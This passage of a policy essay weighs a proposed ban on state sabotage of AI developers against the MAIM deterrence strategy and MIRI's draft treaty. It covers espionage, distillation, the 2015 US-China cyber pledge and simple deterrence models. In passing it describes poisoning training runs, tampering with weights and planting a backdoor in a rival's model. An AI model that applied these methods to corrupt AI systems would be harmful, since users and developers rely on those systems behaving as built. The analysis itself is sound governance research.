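Their ladder of responses starts with espionage to learn what a rival is building and where. Covert sabotage comes next. A well-placed or blackmailed insider might tamper with the weights or training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which gives a saboteur cover. If subtle methods fail, a state can launch an open cyberattack, for example by shutting down a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.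 The next step on their ladder is physical attacks on data centers, which they think will probably be unnecessary, followed by wider hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The authors expect the prospect of sabotage to deter governments from seeking a monopoly. Burying data centers would take years longer, cost far more, and still leave software, staff and power supplies exposed. The authors think rivals don't need to negotiate as long as they all recognize the situation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, adds that each side in a race wants to slow the other down, and that mutual deterrence slows both.

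Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not advocating attacks, but they recommend that governments improve their cyber tools for disabling threatening AI projects, so that states have an alternative to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

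A promise not to use cyberattacks would affect deterrence somewhat differently from better defenses, because a government could break the promise in an emergency if it still had access to its rival's network. The promise would therefore weaken deterrence mainly by stopping agencies from preparing, especially if it also covered pre-positioning. An agency that complied for five years might have no access to a rival's training site when a crisis came, and its government might use missiles sooner.

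Critics doubt that rivals could see each other's AI progress clearly enough for the threat of sabotage to work as a deterrent. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this argument, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to objections of this kind in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not assume that MAIM will stay stable without help. It proposes several stabilizing measures, modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could strike first and feel safe from retaliation. A protective norm would reinforce some of these measures.

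| Proposed measure | Purpose | Effect of a ban on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Make the ladder of responses clear to all sides | Nobody mistakes an attack on a data center for the start of a wider war | Allows talks and hotlines, but undercuts any threat to use cyber sabotage |
| Improve cyber tools for disabling AI projects | States have an alternative to missiles | Forbids their use |
| Agree not to fortify data centers against a superpower | Each side remains vulnerable | Works against it, since the ban is meant to make data centers safer |
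| Keep AI chips from rogue regimes and extremists | Decisions stay with governments that threats can deter | None |
| Build large data centers far from cities | A physical attack would harm fewer people | None, though both aim to spare civilians |
| Inspect facilities and identify ordinary AI services | Rivals can leave harmless projects alone | Supports it |

The proposed understanding on fortification also conflicts with norm 13(g) and both American proposals to designate AI as critical infrastructure, all of which call for better protection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want developers to keep terrorists and other rogue actors away from model weights, but they reject security strong enough to stop a superpower. A government would have to improve its defenses to some level and then stop, and its rivals would have to believe it had stopped.

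Building data centers in remote places would limit the casualties from a missile strike but would do much less to limit the harm from a cyber operation. If hackers shut down an inference site in the desert, they would harm the patients and bank customers who depend on it, wherever they live.

Deterrence and a protective norm overlap most in their use of inspection. Under the deterrence proposal, states could use the threat of sabotage to demand access to a rival's facilities rather than rely on spies alone. Once a state can tell that a site runs consumer services, it can agree with its rivals to reduce the risk of attacks on such sites. A norm protecting those services would put that restraint in writing. To claim the protection, however, a developer might have to let foreign inspectors check what its chips are doing.

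MAIM is also meant to be temporary. Its proponents hope that growing wealth and better relations will eventually let states develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement on how to share the benefits.

### A treaty first, with sabotage to enforce it

MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher had already considered deterrence without a treaty in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They described a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, which they thought might come about by default but would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and could stop it.

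Their institute's draft treaty would give governments much of that visibility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit.

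Members would also have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues say this would make the chips easier to "surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence", which they consider a benefit because it discourages cheating.

Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or any other actor is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. These actions include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, members must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

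The article also limits how members carry out an attack. They may not use it to seize territory or change a government, and they must end it once the threat is gone. They must also name the target publicly and state the conditions for stopping, at the start or as soon as security permits. The protection for civilians is weaker, because members must minimize harm to them and to essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

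A member does not need permission before it acts. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews each action and can respond if it finds the action unjustified. But the draft requires the council to decide by consensus, which appears to let either country, but not smaller members, block a finding against itself.

### Whom the treaty would expose to sabotage

The treaty would allow Protective Actions against any state, including states that never joined and so never accepted its training limits or promised not to retaliate. Members would accept this in advance and promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the treaty's conditions. A state that withdraws would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or permanently disable its large clusters. It could still be targeted afterward.

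The definitions make the article broader than it first appears. An attacker would not have to prove that a company wanted to build superintelligence, because any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits is assumed to have that aim. In the earlier example, a developer trains a commercial model on 100,000 chips for ten weeks. If the chips are H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, the run would pass the limit after about seven hours and finish at about 240 times the limit.

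A state that has validly consented to an act generally cannot claim that the act wronged it. Cyber sabotage of a member's illegal training run, within the limits of Article XII, would therefore probably be lawful and so fall outside norm 13(f). An airstrike is a harder case, because lawyers dispute whether a state can waive in advance the UN Charter's protection against force.

A treaty cannot take rights away from states that have not joined it. To justify attacks on these states, Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 covers a state's response "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any usual sense. A non-member whose data center was bombed would therefore have a strong complaint under the Charter. Scher and colleagues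 acknowledge that they are not experts in international law and offer the treaty text as an illustration.

### What each view could accept

MAIM's central threat conflicts with a ban on sabotaging frontier developers. The ban would forbid both the covert sabotage and the open cyberattacks that MAIM threatens, and the targeted state would not have consented to either. An exception for "destabilizing" projects would not resolve the conflict, because under MAIM each state decides which of its rivals' projects are destabilizing.

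MAIM also conflicts with a narrower ban on poisoning civilian models. Most frontier developers train models to sell to the public, so an agency that corrupts a training run to slow a rival's progress may be corrupting a future consumer product. An agency could obey the ban and still interrupt the run by switching off the data center's cooling, but it would give up the covert methods that *Superintelligence Strategy* values because they cause little diplomatic trouble.

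MIRI's draft treaty could coexist with a ban that allowed enforcement the target state had agreed to, but the two would still conflict over states outside the treaty. The ban would also protect little frontier training inside the coalition, since members would have outlawed any such training that the coalition had not specifically authorized.

Both views are compatible with protecting ordinary services. Scher and colleagues want existing versions of services like ChatGPT to keep running under supervision, and a norm against disrupting them would fit the treaty well. Services outside the coalition would be less secure. The draft denies non-members the right to run large clusters at all, but it presumes a dangerous aim only when they exceed the training limits. A cluster that only answered questions for hospitals would not by itself justify an attack, although another state might claim that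 its owner was about to switch the chips to training.

A norm that protected all inference and left training exposed would not satisfy either group. The 10,000 artificial researchers in the MAIM scenario are copies of a finished model, so running them is inference. A developer could therefore run the project its rivals feared most on hardware the norm protected. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to substantially advance the development of superintelligence, but that judgment becomes less reliable as models improve at research.

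The norm would have to cover services provided to the public and exclude a developer's internal research. Even then, a developer could run its research agents on the same servers that screen hospital scans, and a rival could not shut down the research without interrupting the hospitals' service.

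## Whether sabotage can be banned while spying continues

A ban on sabotage would have to work among governments that still spy on one another. On 19 November 2026, shortly before a summit with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, an interviewer asked Donald Trump whether he would tell China to stop spying on the United States. He replied that the Chinese would ask him to stop, and "I don't know if I'd do that" (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'*). During the same trip, he said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

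Trump was talking about espionage in general. Governments have particular reasons to spy on AI developers, so they are unlikely to exempt them.

### What governments want to learn

One reason for states to keep spying is to get early warning of what rivals can do. Developers test and use their best models internally before releasing them, so a foreign government can learn only part of a rival's capabilities from public products. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, predicts that Chinese hackers will target these internal models for that reason. The United States has the same interest in China's models. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, noted that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects that may matter to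 national security.

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. In a joint statement with other officials, the agency added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Any foreign government that encrypts its secrets would want to know early what the companies had found.

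Governments spy partly to learn what AI developers intend. The same model can write office reports or plan cyberattacks, and a developer's contracts and internal messages may show which use the developer has in mind. Spying can also reveal whether a rival is keeping its promises, including a promise not to sabotage.

Some governments spy to obtain the technology itself. A country whose developers are behind could save years of research and partly offset export controls on chips by stealing it, while the leading country mainly learns how close its rivals are. The leader can therefore give up theft for its companies' benefit much more easily than it can give up spying for warning of rivals' progress.

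### Thefts and intrusions at AI companies

The best-documented thefts involve employees. Mint's *China Is Stealing AI Secrets to Turbocharge Spying, U.S. Says* recounts how federal agents arrested Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple employee, at San Jose airport in July 2018 as he was about to fly to Beijing. Prosecutors charged him with stealing secrets from Apple's self-driving car program, and he later pleaded guilty.

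In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files while covertly working for companies based in China. The files described the building blocks of the data centers where Google trains and runs large models, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google had given Ding access, so he did not need to break in.

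OpenAI suffered a network intrusion in 2023. The Cipher Brief article says that it hit the company's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. Intelligence agencies, which are usually better placed than a company to make that judgment, therefore had no chance to make it.

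*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI as evidence that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to model weights and designs at American laboratories. Arnold names no stolen model, and the claim rests largely on how poorly the laboratories were protected.

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that models at Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from the Rand Corporation, a research institute without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Being vulnerable also doesn't mean the companies were breached, and none of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state.

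### Distillation is a different activity

Most of the official accusations since early 2026 concern distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The company never obtains the stronger model's weights.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that Google researchers first developed it in 2015 for image and speech models. Developers now often use it to create synthetic training data. Academics also distill commercial models, and most people in the field accept this as long as the researchers don't build a commercial competitor.

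OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission. Lawfare reports that Anthropic blamed Chinese laboratories for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary customers.

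The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricking models into exposing proprietary information. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

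In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. They alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies described the practice as tacitly encouraged by China's leaders rather than directed by them. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* similarly reports that the government was likely aware of it. The agencies therefore do not present distillation as a state cyber operation, and a government's promise about its own agencies would not stop it.

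Just Security argues that the United States still has a security interest in stopping distillation, because the extracted capabilities could reach China's armed forces. That is a reason for developers to close accounts and for governments to consider sanctions. It has little bearing on a ban on sabotage, because a distiller with only a customer account cannot corrupt the weights or shut down the training cluster, while an intruder inside the developer's network may be able to do both.

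### The same access can serve both purposes

An intruder usually needs an account with broad permissions to copy a large model, and such an account can often change or delete the files it can read. A developer can separate these permissions so that a stolen account can copy weights but not overwrite them. But even a spy who only wants copies has a reason to seek permission to delete files, because deleting records makes it easier to stay hidden.

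A victim that finds the account therefore learns little about whether the intruder intends to spy or to sabotage. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) says it is "often impossible" to tell whether disruption is the goal, partly because the goal can change during an operation. The agency itself may have no plan beyond keeping its options open.

This uncertainty can be expensive. The developer in the earlier example trains a model on 100,000 chips for ten weeks at $2 per chip per hour. Suppose a foreign agency gains write access (permission to change files) at the end of week four, and engineers discover the intrusion at the end of week seven. The logs record design documents leaving the network and no changes to the model, but an intruder who can change files may have changed the logs too.

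If the engineers cannot rule out tampering, they may go back to the last copy saved before the break-in and repeat three weeks of training, even if the spy changed nothing. That would cost $100.8 million, more than ten times as much as the two-day shutdown in the earlier example, where a saboteur stopped the cooling. The developer could avoid most of the loss by regularly storing copies where no account on the cluster can change them.

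### Four ways to draw the line

Governments could base a ban on an operation's effects, its purpose, its target or how carefully an agency carries it out. The table applies each rule to the intruder in the training cluster and to two variations.

| Basis of the rule | Intruder can copy files but not change them | Intruder can change files but has not | Intruder has also installed a tool for wiping files |
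|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until the tool runs |
| Purpose | Allowed | Unclear | Probably a breach |
| Target, if training clusters are off limits | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Careful conduct | Allowed | Allowed if the agency keeps tight control | Breach |

A rule based on **effect** is the easiest to apply, because investigators need only establish what changed and who changed it. The draft ban on poisoning works this way. The agency in the example would not have broken it, unless the $100.8 million in cleanup costs counts as an effect. Counting those costs would be a mistake, because every victim of spying has to investigate and clean up, so nearly all espionage would count as sabotage. But if they don't count, the rule allows an agency to keep access to every foreign training cluster until a crisis, and the agency breaks the rule only when it causes damage.

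A rule based on purpose would cover such dormant access, but outsiders must infer the purpose. The interface study suggests looking at where the intruder went and what tools it brought. A water utility holds few secrets, so a foreign agency found in its network was probably preparing to disrupt it. Code written for industrial equipment, functions for wiping data and a means of activating many copies at once also point to sabotage.

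Neither clue helps much with the training cluster. It contains some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so a spy has good reason to be there. Someone using an administrator's account can delete a model with the administrator's own tools, so the absence of destructive software is only weak evidence that an intruder doesn't plan sabotage. Finding such software would still be strong evidence that the intruder does.

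A rule based on target would ban intrusion into listed systems, whatever the intruder's intent. If the list included training clusters, an agency would break the rule as soon as it entered one. Governments are unlikely to accept that list, because it would stop them from spying on the systems that interest them most.

States might accept a shorter list of systems that are off limits. It could include cooling and power controls, which hold little that a spy needs. Power readings can show how hard a cluster is working, but an agency can read them without being able to change the settings. The list could also include the systems that deliver finished models and updates to customers, because tampering there could reach millions of people. It would not cover an intruder whose access is to a model's saved files, but it would remove any innocent explanation for a foreign program in a cooling system.

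**Careful conduct** is the approach that interface takes. A working group of 38 practitioners and researchers helped develop its seven "red flags", signs that an operation has become irresponsible and deserves a firm response. They are:

- causing physical harm, injury or death;
- inflicting widespread psychological harm;
- intervening in another country's political processes;
- causing physical disruption or destruction;
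- pre-positioning for civilian disruption;
- preparing a military battleground;
- lacking or losing operational control.

Pre-positioning is the flag that best fits the intruder, but it concerns critical infrastructure that serves civilians, so applying it again raises the dispute over whether AI data centers should be designated as critical infrastructure. The study treats intrusions at research institutions and defense contractors as usually intelligence gathering, unless the intruder brings something like a wiping function. A frontier training cluster resembles a research institution more than a water utility.

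The flag on operational control is more useful here. It covers self-spreading software that can't be reliably stopped, and access points that an agency leaves open for others to find. According to the study, after the Hafnium operations were discovered, the hackers indiscriminately installed backdoors on vulnerable systems, which let other groups in. If an agency did that at an AI developer, criminals could steal the weights. A conduct rule would not prevent a disciplined agency from preparing sabotage, but it would reduce the chance that one government's spying lets others obtain a dangerous model.

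The study also warns that the longer access lasts, the more likely someone else is to find and use it. A government could promise that its agencies will end their access once they have the information they wanted. That would suit an agency seeking a single set of plans, but not one seeking continuous warning of a rival's progress, which is the motive governments are least willing to give up.

Governments could combine these rules, banning damage and alteration, making facility controls and update systems off limits to all intruders, and forbidding destructive tools. Even then, an intruder with write access to the saved model would break no rule until it changed something, so the developer would still have to prepare for sabotage.

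### The 2015 understanding on commercial espionage

The United States and China have already tried to restrict one kind of spying while continuing the rest. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise was a political commitment, not a treaty, and it did not restrict spying for national security. G20 leaders endorsed a similar principle that November.

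The distinction suited the United States, which had long said that it spied for security and did not pass stolen secrets to American companies. It had also put pressure on China by indicting five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit US officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions.

The security company FireEye published the most detailed evidence of what followed. In June 2016 it reported on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It counted about 60 active network compromises by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But another security company, CrowdStrike, had reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had targeted American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the announcement.

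By 2018 American officials had concluded that the commitment had failed. In March the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese commercial hacking continued. In December prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. American and British officials accused China of breaking its 2015 promises, and China denied it.

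Analysts disagree about why the number of detected intrusions fell. The most favorable explanation is that Xi ordered his agencies to hold back because he wanted to avoid sanctions. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. The indictments fit that timing better. Xi's campaign against corruption in the armed forces also fits, since it made it riskier for military hackers to sell their services on the side. At the end of 2015, a military reorganization put the armed forces' cyber units under a new command.

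Commercial spying may also have fallen less than the figures suggest. If the work moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, whose hackers were generally better at hiding, security companies would have detected fewer intrusions even with the same amount of theft. The 2018 charges against hackers linked to that ministry support this explanation. But they are also consistent with China actually holding back until relations worsened and the trade war began, because it then had less to lose by breaking its word.

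The evidence does not settle which of these explanations is correct. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and whether an intrusion broke the promise depended on its intent, which made breaches hard to prove. Stolen designs for a jet engine, for example, can help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer. The timing makes it unlikely that the announcement alone caused the decline, but pressure, including indictments and the threat of sanctions, probably contributed.

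A ban on sabotage would be easier to monitor in one respect than the 2015 US-China agreement on commercial cyber theft, because wrecking a cooling system would be a breach whatever the attacker's motive. But it would be harder to negotiate. In 2015 the United States promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, which it said it had never done, whereas a sabotage ban would require both governments to give up operations they may want in a crisis.

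### What kind of secret are model weights?

The 2015 US-China pledge against commercial cyber theft is hard to apply to stolen model weights because it depends on why the information was stolen. Weights are confidential business information, so an agency would break the pledge by copying them for a Chinese or American company, but not by copying them to help its own military hackers. The theft itself would not show why the agency took the weights, and the agency could give them to a company a year later.

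Weights can also serve as intelligence in the ordinary sense. An agency that has a copy can test it to learn what a rival's unreleased model can do, which gives better warning than a stolen memo could. But the agency cannot get that warning without also getting the working capability that Kurosaki described.

Running stolen weights takes a modest amount of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold a two-terabyte model, and four servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the calculations. Any major intelligence service can obtain four servers, while a company that wanted to offer the model to millions of customers would need thousands of chips. A stolen model is thus easier to use for a few important government tasks than for commercial competition, which is a reason to treat it more as a capability than as a trade secret.

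Arnold reaches a similar conclusion from the defender's side. He wants the United States to classify the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets, with vetted staff and government-audited data centers.

Theft may matter less if stolen technology ages quickly. Several former American officials told reporters in 2023 that engineers could overtake a stolen algorithm within six months, according to Mint. That limits the commercial value of a theft more than the danger, because a model that can find flaws in hospital software will still find them six months later if nobody has repaired them. A thief can also use the stolen model to train smaller and cheaper ones, as the Cipher Brief article warns.

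A ban on sabotage that left spying alone would therefore permit the theft of model weights, which may be the most consequential operation against a frontier developer. Supporters can argue that governments would not agree to a ban without this omission. They could also propose that any government that obtains another country's model weights promise to guard them, keep them from its companies and never publish them. This would extend interface's warning about losing control of hacking tools to AI models. Other governments would struggle to detect a quiet transfer to a company, but if the weights appeared online, the developer could compare them with its own and prove where they came from.

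## Whether the threat of sabotage makes AI competition safer

Governments that banned sabotage but not spying could keep watching one another's AI projects. MAIM, the proposed standoff based on threats of sabotage, depends on this monitoring. For MAIM to work, a government must notice a dangerous project in time and set it back far enough to matter, without starting a war. Critics doubt that governments can do this. If the critics are right, governments would give up less by banning sabotage than MAIM's supporters fear.

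### Seeing a project in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that governments may rely too heavily on what they can count, mainly chips and data centers. A better algorithm can matter as much and is much harder to detect. Senior US officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American developers. Each side also has reason to spread false information about its progress.

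A state that misses a bid for dominance could lose everything MAIM was supposed to protect. But if it mistakes a national cloud-computing program for such a bid, it might sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose ten of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance. An agency that spots 80 percent of the bids and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other projects will flag eight real bids and nine harmless projects.

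Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival developers, and military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centers. MAIM would add talks and inspections, which should reduce mistakes. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that governments would know enough about rivals' projects to use sabotage wisely.

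David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the plan for inspections is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet without inspections they couldn't tell when to carry out the threat. They might have to threaten unrelated targets instead, which other states would treat as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja do not really resolve this. They expect wary rivals to prefer inspections to an all-out race, and think mild early sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far.

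### Where to draw the line

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival state may not consider any single step worth a confrontation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" and ask what level of AI development would be too much.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line that they call an intelligence recursion. A state would cross it by letting a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. But developers may hand over research to AI gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this shift are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers. A foreign agency would have to judge when the research had gone from mostly to fully automated.

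Abecassis also worries that a recursion could happen too quickly for any response, since it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections estimate it would take months to years. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, because outsiders can monitor both. This would hold back advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits.

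Hendrycks and Khoja add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The exact threshold is unknown, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. But this example also counts against MAIM, because if a vague threat of retaliation protects the grid, it may also protect a training cluster. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, from the 2018 US nuclear posture review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American data center.

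### How much delay sabotage would cause

Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved copy. Destroying hardware with a cyberattack is also difficult. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is a harder target because different companies run different machines at different sites. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly.

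If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects to dominate the world may accept the delay. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a related objection in 2025, arguing that a state that gives up its program because of a threat loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it has little reason to give up.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a bid for dominance, which is a more modest aim than making it futile.

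Sabotage might succeed without delaying a rival's AI development. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The US military might then refuse to trust the model for sensitive work. Bluffing would take almost no effort, but it would become less convincing with each use.

Delaney also estimates a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM will slow American AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three probabilities: a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then cause a delay of that length, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The inputs are his personal judgments, and the result is a forecast of whether MAIM will happen, not of whether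 it would make anyone safer.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

The RAND critics mainly worry about escalation. Michael Mazarr, one of Rehman's coauthors, restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In his account, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Both would have to use ambiguous evidence to decide whether to attack, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

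Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defense against it. In their view, graduated responses make war less likely, because a state can show its displeasure with a small cyberattack long before it considers missiles.

Sabotage works as a warning only if the victim understands the message. Covert sabotage is supposed to look like an ordinary failure, and a victim who thinks a training run failed by itself won't see a warning in it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it. This is true if the purpose is to stop a project, but an anonymous attack is a poor way to communicate a red line. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and both sides could then expect to win.

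A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why states might feel more pressure to act first in an AI race than in a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from nuclear war if the strike fails, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth 1,020 when π is 50 percent, and 9,100 when π is 10 percent. A reliable ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting safe. The model assumes that the loser of an AI race has no such protection. It faces domination if the winner controls its AI, and ruin along with the winner if it doesn't.

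Hendrycks and Khoja object to such comparisons because MAIM relies on preventing the project rather than retaliating afterward. But prevention gives each state a reason to act early, which is the pressure in the model.

MAIM also requires leaders to take superintelligence seriously, and that belief can be dangerous. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to attack before a rival's AI shifts the balance of power. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the paper that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Persuading a government to prepare for MAIM may therefore also persuade it that a preventive war is worth considering.

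### A hypothetical race

A simple example with invented numbers shows when the threat works. State A is nine months ahead of State B. A must have superintelligence at least six months before B to turn it into lasting dominance. B has an 80 percent chance of detecting A's project in time to sabotage it, which would delay A by four months. A values dominance at 100 points, not trying at zero, and a failed bid at −50 because of the wasted investment and the hostility the bid causes.

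If B detects the project, A's lead falls to five months and the bid fails. A therefore has a 20 percent chance of success and an average payoff of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20. The threat deters A, unless A can change its plan.

| A's plan | Lead without sabotage | Lead after sabotage | Chance of detection | Chance of success | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly and test fully | 9 months | 5 months | 80% | 20% | −20 |
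| Hide the project, which takes 2 extra months | 7 months | 3 months | 30% | 70% | +55 |
| Work openly but skip 3 months of safety tests | 12 months | 8 months | 80% | 100% | +100 |

Secrecy and haste both defeat the threat of sabotage here. A's payoff for haste also leaves out the risk of losing control of an untested system, which would harm B too.

B could counter haste with more destructive sabotage. An eight-month delay would cut the hasty project's lead to four months and bring A's average payoff back to −20, but it would not help against a hidden project that B probably won't find. Inspections that raised the chance of finding a hidden project to 90 percent would reduce the payoff of secrecy to −35. B would need both improvements. Even then, A might retaliate by delaying B's project just as long, which would restore A's original lead. This is much like the stalemate in Abecassis's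 exercises.

The threat of sabotage can also fail to deter a state that fears its rival. The example assumes that A loses nothing by staying out of the race. If A expects B to make its own bid, staying out might be worth −30 to A, and a bid with an average payoff of −20 becomes the better choice. The threat deters a frightened state only if that state also has some assurance about what its rival will do.

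### Combining a norm with the threat

Governments could try to keep some threat of sabotage while banning the most harmful kinds. For example, they could ban only sabotage of civilian inference, ban all sabotage except against dangerous projects, or ban only sabotage that causes physical or irreversible damage.

**Protecting civilian inference only** would require the smallest concession from supporters of MAIM, since they already want to spare consumer services. In AI Frontiers, Arnold doubts that American or Chinese officials would quickly and accurately distinguish those services from dangerous projects. Since research agents can run on the same servers as public services, a ban on attacking those servers would also make it easy for State A to hide dangerous research, and State B would need inspections to expose it.

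A general ban with an exception above a danger threshold would protect more developers, but governments would have to agree on the threshold. Automated AI research is close to what governments fear, but outsiders can't easily measure it. Computing power is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it could miss a project that used fewer chips more efficiently, as DeepSeek did.

They would also have to agree on who decides that a project has crossed the threshold, without leaving the decision to the accuser alone or giving the accused a veto. One compromise would require the accuser to present its evidence and allow a short period for inspection before acting. The accused developer could use that time to move copies of its model, so supporters of MAIM would probably want an exemption for emergencies. Making an exception for sabotage in a voluntary norm would also not make the sabotage lawful.

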